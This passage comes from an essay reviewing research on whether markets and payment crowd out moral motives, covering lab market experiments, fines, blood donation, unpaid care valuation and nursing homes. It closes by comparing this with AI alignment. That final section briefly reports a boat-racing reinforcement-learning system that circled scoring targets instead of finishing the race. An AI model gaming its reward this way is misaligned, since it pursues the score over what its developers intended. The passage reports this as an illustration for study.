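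They also point out that about the same share of mice died when people decided alone (45.9%) as when they bargained in pairs (47.7%). Falk and Szech had argued that far fewer should have died in the pairs, because a deal takes two willing people. If 45.9% of people are willing, the chance that two random people both are is 45.9% of 45.9%, or 21.1%. But this calculation overlooks unequal deals. Suppose half of all people would let a mouse die for €5 and the other half would want €15. If each person decided alone whether to take €10, half would accept. If random pairs bargained over €20, the only pairs unable to agree would be the quarter in which both people want €15. Up to three-quarters of the mice could therefore die although nobody's morals had changed. So we can infer little from the death rates unless we know the lowest price each person would take.

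Another of Breyer and Weimann's objections proved more damaging. People who decided alone chose once, whereas traders played ten rounds, and only one round, chosen at random, counted. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price she accepted in any round.

### Ten chances to give in

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020; journal version 2023), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The students saw this as a moral choice, since 61 of 62 in a separate group expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate.

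In the market version, two students bargained over how to divide the 20 francs. In the other version, one student decided and the other had no say. Students in each version decided either once or ten times. The table shows the share who gave up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One student decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two students bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

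Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's gap, 41.2% against 74.5%, when they compared a single decision by one student with ten rounds of bargaining. But bargaining made almost no difference among people who decided once, and the difference among those who decided ten times could easily be due to chance. They concluded that repetition had caused the gap and that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that markets erode moral values, but they did not conclude that markets never do so. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

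Repetition matters partly because students are classified by the lowest price they name, so a wavering student has ten chances to give in. Of the 98 students who decided ten times without bargaining, 41 named the same price every time, and they were no more likely to take the money than students who chose once. Of the 57 who changed their price, 51 went down to 10 francs or less at least once, but only 24 did so in every round. When students are classified by their typical round instead, about 57% would accept 10 francs or less, with or without bargaining, which is still more than for a single decision. One possible reason is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well once feel entitled to behave worse later.

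Ziegler and colleagues also controlled for repetition, but did find an effect of markets. In their experiment, five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and every trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF worth about €1.50, for measles vaccines. Other participants valued the same donations without trading, as many times as the traders traded. Compared with these participants, people were less moral in a market where each person could trade one unit. In a market where any one trader could supply everyone, people traded about as much as completely selfish people would. There, 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, against 16% in the one-unit market.

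The main reason seems to have been the excuse that somebody else would trade anyway. People traded more when they believed that others would trade in their place. To check whether a few callous people had made most of the trades, Ziegler and colleagues formed a market of people whose earlier choices had all been close to the average, and this group traded just as heavily. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every market, so they mostly kept the moral standard but stopped following it.

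The two experiments disagree partly because they use different comparisons. When two people bargain, a deal gives money to both, so someone may agree partly for her partner's sake. Bartling and colleagues included a partner in both versions, which isolates the effect of bargaining. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, people who decided alone weighed only their own money against the donation. This comparison is closer to that between entering a market and staying out of it, but it does not show that bargaining itself makes people less moral.

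Real markets also give people chances to act well. Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao tested this in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015) by letting people trade fair products and cheaper ones that harmed a third party. People kept trading the fair products. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Swiss consumers chose the fair option 14 percentage points more often when they decided individually than in the market, but this difference was not always statistically significant. FORRT's replication record for the paper lists one later replication, which succeeded.

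### Forty-five versions of one question

Because such results depend so much on the details of an experiment, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers received 95 designs and chose 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of these 45 designs, with or without competition.

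In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10p for each. Those in the competitive version also earned a 70p bonus if they reported more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, people in the competitive version tried to win £10 by positioning sliders on a screen. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, a very small effect. If you picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

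The effect also varied widely between designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such designs. Of the designs tested, four produced strong evidence of harm and one produced strong evidence of improvement. Other teams' ratings of the designs' quality did not explain the variation.

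A single experiment with mice or vaccines is therefore weak evidence about markets in general, even if its result is correct. Huber and colleagues also note that their participants competed with strangers, and that people might care about the outcome differently if they knew their rivals. The study also tested competition, not payment. The two can occur separately, as when Grace is paid to look after Leo without competing with anyone, or two sisters compete for their father's approval.

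### Small payments for favours

Experiments on payment for help are closer to friendship. In *Effort for Payment*, Heyman and Ariely (2004) imagine a woman who wants support while giving birth and could ask a friend, hire a doula (a professional birth coach), or ask a friend who is a doula. They propose that people treat a request without money as a social matter and help as much as they can. They also propose that once money comes up, people compare the effort with the pay, so a small payment may get less help than no payment.

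In one experiment, 159 students spent three minutes dragging circles across a computer screen, a task chosen because it was boring. Students who received 10 cents dragged fewer circles than students who received nothing, and students who received $4 dragged more than those who received 10 cents. Students paid in jelly beans dragged about as many circles as unpaid students, whether they got five beans or half a pound. In another experiment, 90 students worked on number puzzles, the last of which had no solution. Those who got 50 cents, or a chocolate bar described as costing 50 cents, gave up sooner than those who got nothing.

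The remaining experiment asked 614 students how likely an average student would be to help load a sofa into a van. They expected less help for 50 cents than for nothing, and more for $5 than for 50 cents. They expected no more help for a box of chocolates than for a chocolate bar, but when the description gave the price of the chocolate, they answered much as they did for cash. Heyman and Ariely concluded that mentioning a price is enough to make people treat a favour as paid work.

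These results are less secure than they first appeared. The journal later published an *Expression of Concern* by its editor and one of the original researchers (Bauer and Ariely, 2021). A computer check had found 13 mismatches between the reported test statistics and their p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance). If the recalculated values are right, six results that the paper called statistically significant were not. All six concern the sofa and the puzzles, not the circles. The paper may have mislabelled t statistics as F statistics, which would explain nearly all the mismatches, but Ariely could not find the original data, so nobody can confirm this.

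Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, repeated the sofa experiment in two larger studies. In the first study, 2,203 Americans each read about one offer and rated from 1 to 11 how likely the average person was to help. The average rating was 3.6 for 50 cents and about 6.2 when the offer did not mention payment. This supports the claim that a token payment can be worse than none. But in the second, 999 British people each rated every offer and thought 50 cents would work slightly better than nothing.

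Someone who sees all the offers together may reason that 50 cents must be better than nothing, while someone who sees only the 50 cents may find it insulting. A friend who helps you move house receives one offer, so the first study is a better guide to how she would react. But both studies asked people to predict what strangers would do for a stranger, and a friend might find a token payment funny rather than insulting.

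The replication did not support the claim that mentioning a gift's price makes people treat it like a cash payment. Raising a cash payment from 50 cents to $5 increased the expected help by 3.5 points. A more expensive chocolate increased it by about 1.2 points when the description left out the price and 1.1 when it gave the price.

### A fine for late parents

Penalties can weaken moral motives too. *A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini, reports a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres roughly doubled, and it did not fall when they dropped the fine.

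*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the usual explanation, which is that the fine worked like a price and turned the teacher's extra time into a commodity. Suppose a father would gain £6 from an extra 20 minutes at work, but would feel so guilty about keeping the teacher waiting that he would pay £8 to avoid the guilt, so he comes on time. If a £3 fine makes him think he is buying the teacher's time, his guilt disappears and he comes late, because he gains more than he pays. A £10 fine would make him come on time again. But if the centre abolishes the £3 fine and his guilt does not return, he will keep coming late, because he faces neither guilt nor a fine.

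Gneezy and Rustichini suggest another explanation, which does not require parents to feel less guilty. The agreement between parents and a day-care centre is incomplete, so parents may not know what will happen if they are often late. The teachers might become unfriendly, or the centre might ask the family to leave. Parents learn from a small fine that the consequences are mild, and they still know this after the fine is removed.

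An experiment could tell these explanations apart by using centres that had already promised never to punish lateness. Introducing a fine there would not teach parents that the consequences were milder than they had feared. If lateness still rose, parents' loss of guilt would be the better explanation. If it fell, the parents in the original study had probably learned from the fine that their centre was lenient.

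Another limitation is that the study recorded only weekly averages for each centre (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*). Averages cannot show whether many parents were late occasionally or a few were late every day. The difference matters to the teachers, who might forgive a parent for being late once but resent one who treats them as a paid evening service.

### Compensation for nuclear waste

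In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village and possible site for storing nuclear waste. 51% said they would accept the site if parliament chose their village. When the economists repeated the question with an offer of a yearly payment to every resident, support fell to 25%. Boston Review reports that larger offers, up to $8,700 a year per person, did not raise support.

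The Wolfenschiessen result differs from those about fines and favours. A large enough fine should make the late father arrive on time, and people expect $5 to persuade more helpers than 50 cents. In Wolfenschiessen, at least half of those who had agreed without payment refused when offered money, and offering more did not change their minds. 83% of those who refused the payment explained that they could not be bribed.

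An offer of money can also make people suspect that the danger is greater than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered this possibility and found that few residents thought a larger payment meant a larger risk. The bribery explanation is more convincing, although people do not always know why they change their minds. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the effect. Someone who had just agreed out of civic duty might have felt that accepting money a minute later would make her first answer look insincere. The residents were also answering a survey, and some might have voted differently if $8,700 a year had really been on offer.

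### Titmuss and Arrow on blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the sociologist Richard Titmuss made the most famous claim about crowding out, that buying blood "represses the expression of altruism". He compared Britain, where unpaid volunteers gave all the blood for transfusions, with the United States, where commercial blood banks bought some of it, typically from poor people. Titmuss argued that the American system had more shortages, wasted more blood, cost more and carried a greater risk of contamination.

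Paid blood can be more dangerous even if payment does not weaken anyone's generosity, because a person who badly needs the money has a reason to hide an illness. Comparing Britain with the United States cannot show that payment caused the shortages, since the two countries also differed in their health systems, their poverty and much else.

Arrow asked why paying some people for blood should stop others from giving it. He reasoned that a country that allows sales alongside voluntary donation only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give for nothing still can. His welfare theorems rest on the same reasoning, because they assume that an option is worth the same to someone whatever else is for sale. Titmuss answered that a market changes the gift itself. A donor gives a stranger something that only generosity can provide when nobody can buy blood, but if a hospital can buy the same pint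 for $50, her gift saves the hospital $50.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim in a field experiment published in 2008. They invited students in Gothenburg, Sweden, to take the health examination required of new blood donors. One group received no payment, another received 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to charity. Among women, payment reduced the share who agreed from 52% to 30%, but 53% agreed when they could give the money away. Payment made no significant difference to men. The women's results support Titmuss, but the experiment measured whether people would become donors, not how much blood they gave.

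In larger field trials with the American Red Cross, by contrast, rewards increased donations. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for coming to give blood, and the more valuable cards increased donations more. Rewards did not increase the share of donors whom the Red Cross had to turn away as ineligible, which is evidence against Titmuss's worry about safety. But some of the extra donors would otherwise have given blood at a nearby session that offered no reward, so the total supply rose by less than the figures for each session suggest.

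Differences in the rewards and the participants could explain why the results conflict, although neither experiment tested this. A gift card may feel more like a thank-you present than a wage. Many of the Americans had also given blood before. A student who has never given blood may question her own motives if she accepts $7, whereas a regular donor already knows why she gives.

The American results also do not show that payment left generosity unchanged. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would give blood for nothing, and a reward puts off 8 of them but attracts 15 others, so 47 people give. A hospital would be right to offer the reward, because patients need blood and it does not matter which suitable donor it comes from. But payment would still have crowded out the generosity of 8 people, so Titmuss could be right that payment displaces generosity even if he was wrong that it reduces the supply.

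### Why a payment might backfire

Researchers have proposed several ways that payment could crowd out moral motives. It may change how people see the situation, as when a parent treats a fine as the price of a teacher's time. It may spoil their self-image, because someone who accepts $7 for blood can no longer be sure she gave it out of kindness. Or it may lead people to infer something about whoever offers it, for example that a government thinks it can buy votes.

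The option to give the money to charity in the Swedish experiment is the best evidence for the self-image explanation. More women agreed when they had this option. Seeing blood as a commodity does not easily explain the difference, because the price was 50 kronor either way. Giving the money away let a donor show herself, and anyone else who knew, that she was not doing it for the money. But the option also changed the message, since it suggested that the organisers expected donors to be generous. The experiment therefore makes the self-image explanation more likely but does not rule out an effect of the message.

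The Swiss survey gives the best evidence that the message a payment sends matters, because so many residents mentioned bribery. But someone who refuses a bribe may also be protecting her self-image. The day-care study could mean that parents treated the fine as a price, or that they learned how lenient the centres were. None of these studies separates all the mechanisms.

What someone should do instead of paying depends on why payment would weaken the moral motive. Suppose Maya spends a Saturday helping Priya move house. If £20 would make Maya feel like a removal worker, a larger sum might get more boxes moved but would not make the day feel like a favour again. If Maya would worry about seeming greedy, Priya could offer to give the £20 to a charity that Maya supports. If the money would suggest that Priya does not want to owe Maya anything, Priya would do better to buy lunch and help when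 Maya moves.

### From mice and blood to friends

The mouse and vaccine experiments are least informative about friendship, because they measure whether people will harm a third party for money, and someone can pay a friend for help without hurting anyone else. Ziegler and colleagues' main explanation also applies poorly to friends. A trader can tell herself that if she refuses, another trader will take her place, but Maya cannot say that about her company, because nobody else can provide it. The excuse is more tempting when others can do part of what a friend or relative does. A son may visit his mother less often because a carer comes every day to make her lunch and would notice if she fell, and he may overlook that the carer cannot replace his visits.

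Blood donation is a better comparison because the donors are doing a favour. But a hospital needs the blood whatever the donor's reasons, so it can make up for lost generosity by paying more people. A lonely man cannot replace his friends this way. Suppose he offers his neighbours £10 for each visit. Two friends who used to come for nothing stop coming, and five other people start. He gets more visits, so the payment would look like a success in a trial that counted them. Yet he has lost two people who came because they liked him, and he may not know whether the other five do. Experiments that count donations or hours of help can therefore miss the loss that matters most in friendship.

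The nuclear waste survey concerns what citizens owe their country, which is very different from affection. But it suggests that even a large sum can offend people who were willing to help, which fits the indignation most people would feel if a billionaire offered to buy their friendship. Friends, however, know each other well enough to correct a misunderstanding, while a villager who thinks parliament is bribing her has nobody to ask. If Priya's £20 offends Maya, Priya can explain that she was worried about Maya's petrol costs.

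The day-care study is the most relevant to care, because parents and teachers saw each other regularly and the teachers' extra time had been partly a favour. Its most worrying result is that lateness stayed high after the fine ended. If payments among relatives work the same way, a family that starts paying an aunt for her Fridays with Leo might not be able to restore the old arrangement by stopping the payments.

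A more direct test would follow pairs of friends or relatives for several months after one started helping the other. Researchers could offer payment to some of the helpers, chosen at random, and later stop it. They would need to record how many hours of help each person gave and whether the pair still chose to see each other when neither needed help.

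## Surveys and records of friendship, unpaid care and paid care

Economists can use surveys to put a money value on friendship. Interviewers ask thousands of people how satisfied they are with their lives, what they earn and how often they see their friends. Researchers then estimate how much extra satisfaction goes with seeing friends more often, and how large a rise in income would go with the same increase.

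Suppose people rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Suppose also that seeing friends often adds 0.2 points, and so does each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, which means multiplying income by about 2.72. A woman on £20,000 who rarely sees her friends would then need about £54,400, or £34,400 more, to be as satisfied as a woman on £20,000 who sees hers often.

The same numbers also produce a much lower figure, about £12,600 a year. If the sociable woman lost that much income, she would be only as satisfied as the woman who rarely sees her friends. The two figures differ because the calculation uses the log of income, so a pound counts for more when income is lower. As with Ben's day off, the analyst has to choose between what people would accept and what they would pay.

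In *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours*, Powdthavee (2008) applied this method to the British Household Panel Survey, which followed the same people from year to year. He estimated that seeing more of friends, relatives and neighbours was worth up to £85,000 a year in life satisfaction. He also found that actual changes in income had very little effect on happiness. This helps explain why the estimate is so large, since the less money adds to satisfaction, the more of it is needed to match the effect of anything else.

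Small errors in the estimated effect of income therefore change the estimated value of friendship a lot. If the true effect of log income in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, seeing friends often would be worth about £13,000 rather than £34,400. If it were 0.1, the figure would be £127,800.

A survey might underestimate the effect of income on satisfaction for several reasons. People misreport their earnings, and random mistakes make the link between income and satisfaction look weaker than it is. A raise may also come with longer hours or a worse commute, which offset some of its benefit. Following the same people over time rules out a cheerful temperament as the reason some people have both more friends and higher satisfaction. But most people's incomes change little from one year to the next, so mistakes make up a larger share of the measured changes than of the measured differences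 between people.

The estimated effect of friends could also be too large, since people may go out more when they already feel good. But if people who are doing well in life are more likely to be promoted, the survey will overstate the effect of income and therefore understate the monetary value of friends. Lottery wins would be a better guide to the effect of income, because luck decides who gets the money.

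Even a perfect estimate would not be a price, because nobody in the survey turned down £85,000 to keep seeing friends. Few people ever see their income almost triple, so the researcher also has to extrapolate from small changes to a very large one. The method puts a value on how often people see friends, whoever the friends are, so it cannot show whether a new friend would make up for losing Maya. It also cannot show whether friendship and money can be measured on the same scale. Priya might rate her life at 5 both abroad and at home, and still deny that the two lives were equally good.

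The surveys are more useful as a warning against judging welfare by income alone. If contact with friends matters roughly as much as the surveys suggest, a town's residents could become richer but less satisfied by working through evenings they used to spend together.

### Two ways to value unpaid care

Statisticians start measuring unpaid care with hours rather than satisfaction. They ask people to record what they did during a day, add up the time spent on care and housework, and multiply it by a wage. That wage is either what it would cost to hire someone to do the task (the replacement-cost method) or what the person doing it could have earned instead (the opportunity-cost method).

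If a surgeon who earns £60 an hour and a shop assistant who earns £12 each spend an hour bathing a child, the replacement cost is the same for both, perhaps £13. The opportunity cost is five times as high for the surgeon, although her child may be no cleaner or happier than the shop assistant's.

Statistics Canada has applied both methods to the same hours. Besporstov and Sinclair, in *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household work in Canada*, used a 2015 survey of how people spent their time and updated the wages to 2019. The totals in the table come from Statistics Canada, and the hourly figures are those totals divided by the 31.6 billion hours of work.

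| Method | Value in 2019 (billion Canadian dollars) | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost, before tax | 860.2 | $27.23 |
| Opportunity cost, after tax | 754.9 | $23.90 |
| Replacement cost | 581.6 | $18.41 |

Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* gives a highest estimate of 37.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), which is 48% above the lowest, 25.2%. Besporstov and Sinclair explain that the average wage of all employees includes the pay of doctors, engineers and executives, who earn more than the people a family would hire to cook, clean or mind children.

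The $5.49 gap between the after-tax hourly wage assigned to family carers ($23.90) and the hourly cost of a hired carer ($18.41) mostly reflects differences in pay between occupations, and it would exist even if families were indifferent to who did the caring. If a daughter had really turned down an hour's paid work to provide the care herself, and thought a hired carer equally skilled, her own care would be worth at least $5.49 more to her than the hired carer's. But the Canadian method assigns everyone the average wage for their age, sex and province, including people who could not have found a job, so the gap does not measure the value of having a relative do the work.

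### What the newest accounts count

Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, valued unpaid household services in 2023 at £1.7 trillion, or 61% of GDP, in its latest account, published in December 2025. The figure includes much besides care, such as cooking, laundry, gardening and driving oneself somewhere. *Americans' Unpaid Caregiving Is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year* (2026), from the campaign group National Partnership for Women & Families, counts only time spent caring for and helping other people, and values it at 3.6% of American GDP using the wages of paid carers. Most of the difference between 61% and 3.6% comes from what the two estimates include, so it isn't evidence that people in one country are more caring than people in the other.

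According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026), Australians did 12.3 billion hours of unpaid care, including volunteering, between July and September 2025. The hours were worth A$461.1 billion at the wages of matching occupations and A$306 billion at the minimum wage. Both figures are replacement costs, so two versions of the same method can differ as much as the two methods did in Canada.

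The number of hours is uncertain too. A father who cooks for himself and his son is only partly doing childcare, and a time diary cannot show how much of the cooking was for his son. The ABS counts half of such housework as care, according to its *Update to measuring unpaid care and modelling sex and age* (2025). Counting a quarter would have cut the total hours by about 26%. Parents also differ in how they describe minding a child while doing something else. Some may not think of it as an activity, and others may report doing it 24 hours a day.

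A rise in the estimated value of unpaid care need not mean that people are getting more care. The ONS found that the value of unpaid adult care in Britain grew by 81% between 2019 and 2023, but that higher prices explained much of the growth. It derives those prices from the cost of residential care. If care homes raise their fees, the recorded value of a son's weekly visits to help his mother rises, even though he gives the same help as before.

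### What the methods leave out

The British and Canadian accounts both define household work by what economists call the third-party criterion. An activity counts if someone could hire another person to do it "without changing their utility to the members of the household". Cooking usually counts, but sleeping doesn't, because nobody can do it for you. Applied strictly, the rule includes care only to the extent that a hired person could provide it, so the accounts leave out what only a parent can give, as does Folbre's estimate for parents' time.

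The rule also affects replacement wages. Besporstov and Sinclair left nurses and teachers out of their list of possible replacements because a registered nurse would not provide the same thing as a relative. This was consistent with the rule and lowered their average replacement wage, so the replacement cost depends partly on a judgement about which jobs resemble family care.

Opportunity cost has a different gap, because it counts only the earnings a carer loses and ignores whatever else people get from care or paid work. Payne, in *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, guidance for the international system of national accounts, cites an American survey in which people were in an unpleasant state of mind for 14% of their unpaid working time and 27% of their paid working time. If a mother would rather read to her son than answer emails, the lost wage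 overstates what she gives up by reading to him. It may understate what a daughter gives up when she has to lift her father at three in the morning.

The method also brings unequal pay into the results. When employers pay women less than men, an hour of a woman's care has a lower opportunity cost than an hour of her husband's. The method also misses some of carers' long-term losses, such as a promotion. *The hidden cost of unpaid care* (Maheshwari, 2025), written for the charity Carers Trust, estimates only what people lose when they cut or stop paid work because of caring. This estimate is more useful to a government deciding whether to help carers stay in work, but it excludes everyone who cares without reducing their paid work.

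Payne warns that money values are unlikely to capture everything unpaid work contributes, and recommends publishing the hours as well. This seems sensible, because a government that wants to know who is exhausted can learn more from a carer's 50 hours a week than from the value of those hours at the minimum wage.

Even the lowest estimates show that markets supply only part of the care and housework people depend on. But the totals cannot show what would happen if families tried to buy all of it. Canadians could not hire substitutes for 31.6 billion hours of work at $18.41 an hour, because wages would rise long before families found enough workers.

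### What carers earn

Replacement cost may understate the value of unpaid care, because the wages it relies on may be low for reasons that have little to do with the value of the work. Statistics Canada's *Measuring the value of women's contribution to the Canadian economy* (2023) reports that the market pays less for caregiving than for tasks that men mostly do, such as repairs. This comparison alone does not show that carers are underpaid, since repairs may require more training or involve more danger.

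In 2002, Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre compared what young American workers earned in care work and in other work over several years. They adjusted for education, experience and many features of the jobs. They also compared the same people's pay in both kinds of work, so that lasting differences between people who become carers and people who do not would not distort the result. Most care jobs still paid less, typically by 5% to 10%.

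One explanation for carers' lower pay is that they enjoy the work enough to accept it. If so, the wage gap is no worse than paying people less to work in a pleasant office than in a noisy one. Another explanation is that many people who need care have little money, and governments pay for much of the care from tight budgets. Carers' commitment to their patients may also keep wages low. The pay data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but only the first would mean that carers get something in return for the lower wage.

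An account that values a mother's care at a childminder's wage has the same problem. If childminders earn 10% less than people in comparable jobs, the account also values the mother's hours 10% lower.

### When private equity firms buy nursing homes

Low pay may harm carers without harming the people they look after. The best evidence on whether the pursuit of profit can harm patients comes from American nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, and often a lot of borrowing, then try to sell them at a profit a few years later. They owned less than 1% of skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*.

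Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private equity ownership increased patients' mortality by 11%. Where 100 patients would otherwise have died during their stay or in the following 90 days, about 111 did. The study used records of more than 7 million patients from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

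Simply comparing death rates would have been misleading, because private equity firms may buy homes that were already unusually good or bad, and because death rates may change over time for reasons unrelated to the purchase. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured how death rates changed at each home after the purchase, and compared that with the change over the same period at homes that no private equity firm bought.

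After a purchase, homes also took in patients at lower risk of dying, which could hide a decline in care. To account for this, the researchers used the distance between where patients lived and each home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and living near a particular home should not by itself affect how ill someone is.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients live near a home owned by a private equity firm and 1,000 similar patients live further away. Of the first group, 600 go to that home, compared with 200 of the second. If 166 people in the first group die and 160 in the second, living nearby has led to 400 more patients entering the home and 6 more deaths. That is 1.5 extra deaths for every 100 patients whose choice depended on distance. The calculation compares everyone who lives nearby with everyone who lives further away, whether or not they chose the home, so the result is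 not distorted if the home attracts healthier patients.

The result could be misleading if living near such a home affects patients in some other way. For example, if local hospitals got worse at about the time private equity firms bought the nearby nursing homes, the hospitals could have caused the extra deaths. Comparing the same homes over time removes constant differences between areas, but not changes of this kind.

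Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners because so many American nursing homes were already run for profit. The result therefore reflects more than a difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes. Private equity firms bought both independent homes and homes in chains, so the researchers could also separate the firms' effect from that of joining a chain.

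*Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, the first version of the study, estimated a 10% increase in mortality, which implied 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The published version put the increase at 11%. But the method measures the effect on patients who would have gone to a different home if they had lived elsewhere, and Gupta described the overall picture to Knowledge at Wharton as "nuanced effects with adverse outcomes for a subset of patients". The figure of 20,150 comes from multiplying the estimate by all the patients in private equity homes, which assumes that the effect was the same for the rest.

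Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell after the purchases. This only partly fits the multitask model, in which workers neglect unmeasured tasks in favour of measured ones. Inspectors measure compliance, so it should have improved if managers had merely shifted effort towards it. Cost-cutting is a better explanation, and it could be profitable if frail residents cannot easily move elsewhere.

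The study is evidence that the owner's incentives matter. It provides little evidence about whether payment spoils care, because the nurses in every home were paid. A family choosing a nursing home has more reason to ask about staffing than to worry that the staff are paid.

### Markets and concern for strangers

Nursing-home records show what happens to patients when an owner has more to gain from cutting costs, but not whether living in a market society makes people care less about each other. Researchers have compared whole societies to study that question.

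*Do Markets Make Us Fair, Trusting* describes experiments that Henrich and his colleagues ran among diverse populations around the world. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the second person would accept any amount and the first would offer as little as possible.

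The first round of this research, published in 2001, covered 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, and were usually higher where people traded more. A later round measured each household's exposure to markets by the share of its food it bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People who bought more of their food tended to offer a more equal split.

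Factors other than trade also influenced offers. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and share out the catch by detailed rules, made some of the most generous offers. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half, and others rejected these offers. In those societies, accepting a large gift puts you in the giver's debt. So people seem to have played the game by the rules of everyday life, and a high offer was not always a sign of kindness.

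Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. He counted a group as more exposed to markets if it used money and traded with other communities. The folklore of such groups gave more prominence to helping others, to trust, and to guilt, shame and anger. It also gave more emphasis to universalist values, meaning moral rules that apply to strangers as well as to relatives and neighbours.

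This could mean that people learn to treat strangers fairly by trading, because a reputation for cheating is bad for business. But people who already trusted strangers would also find it easier to trade with them. Or something else, such as a strong ruler who punished thieves, could have encouraged both trade and trust.

Enke tried to separate these possibilities by looking at geography. People have more reason to trade if they live near an old trade route or if the land around them varies, for example if one village has fish and the next has grain. Groups in such places had more exposure to markets, and their folklore contained more of the moral themes he was looking for. Morality doesn't determine where fish are found, so this is some evidence that markets influenced morality. Enke calls it tentative, and trade routes also bring preachers and refugees, who could also have changed people's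 morals. Folklore is an indirect measure of morality too, since meeting many dishonest traders might lead a village to tell many stories about honest ones.

Comparing people within one society avoids some of these problems. In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (2024), the economist Devesh Rustagi compared members of the same clans in Ethiopia who differed in exposure to markets, and found that exposure strengthened civic values. His explanation is that buyers cannot easily tell whether livestock are healthy, so strangers need rules and honesty to trade them. Markets in goods whose quality is obvious might not have the same effect.

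Evidence from richer countries is less encouraging. *Markets and Morality* reports that the effect of markets on people's commitment to moral rules, as opposed to judging acts by their results, was reversed in higher-income countries. It also reports no statistically significant effects there on donations or attitudes towards outsiders. The benefits of trade for herders and farmers, who had few other dealings with strangers, therefore may not extend to people who already buy almost everything they use.

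These studies fit Smith's view that trade lets people cooperate beyond their circle of friends. They are also consistent with the laboratory markets in which traders gave up donations for profit, because a society can have strong norms of fairness that particular trades tempt people to break. But the ultimatum game pairs strangers, and a person who treats strangers fairly may be a good or a bad friend.

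Concern for strangers might even weaken closer ties. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke explains that societies with strong extended families tend to put loyalty to relatives and neighbours first, whereas those with looser family ties extend fairness to strangers. Suppose one woman would split £100 by giving her sister £90 and a stranger £10, while another would give her sister £60 and the stranger £40. The second woman is more universalist. She might love her sister less than the first woman does, or she might love her just as much but think the stranger needs the money more. To find out, researchers would have to ask what each woman does when her sister is ill.

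## How the limits of markets compare with the AI alignment problem

How a woman divides £100 between her sister and a stranger is an imperfect measure of how much she loves her sister. Aligning an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making it act on what the relevant people actually value. AI developers also rely on imperfect measures, because they train a system on something they can score, and the score may leave out much of what people care about.

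In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system tries out actions and learns which ones bring the highest total score. A reward function determines the score by assigning a number to each action in each situation. If it scores the wrong actions highly, the system can become very good at them. For example, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to circle the same targets and never finished the race.

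Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that economists had been studying problems like AI alignment for decades. They compared it with markets as a whole and with contracts between two people.

### A market as a form of alignment

In their view, the first welfare theorem describes a kind of alignment, because ideal markets reach the outcome ranked highest by a social welfare function that weights people by wealth. Ann, for example, counted seven times as much as Ben. By the second theorem, a society that prefers other weights could redistribute wealth before people trade.

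Somebody still has to choose the weights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from Arrow's work that a coherent ranking for a whole society requires collective judgments about which values to pursue and inevitably conflicts with some people's values. A reward function for an AI system that affects many people has the same problem.

Real markets also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention caring for one's own children and the right to fair treatment as things people cannot fully trade. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists love and friendship among the things whose value markets miss or price in obviously distorted ways. He cites Sandel for this and offers no new argument. He uses the point to explain that "value" in discussions of alignment means what is good and worth promoting, which a developer could not find by looking up prices.

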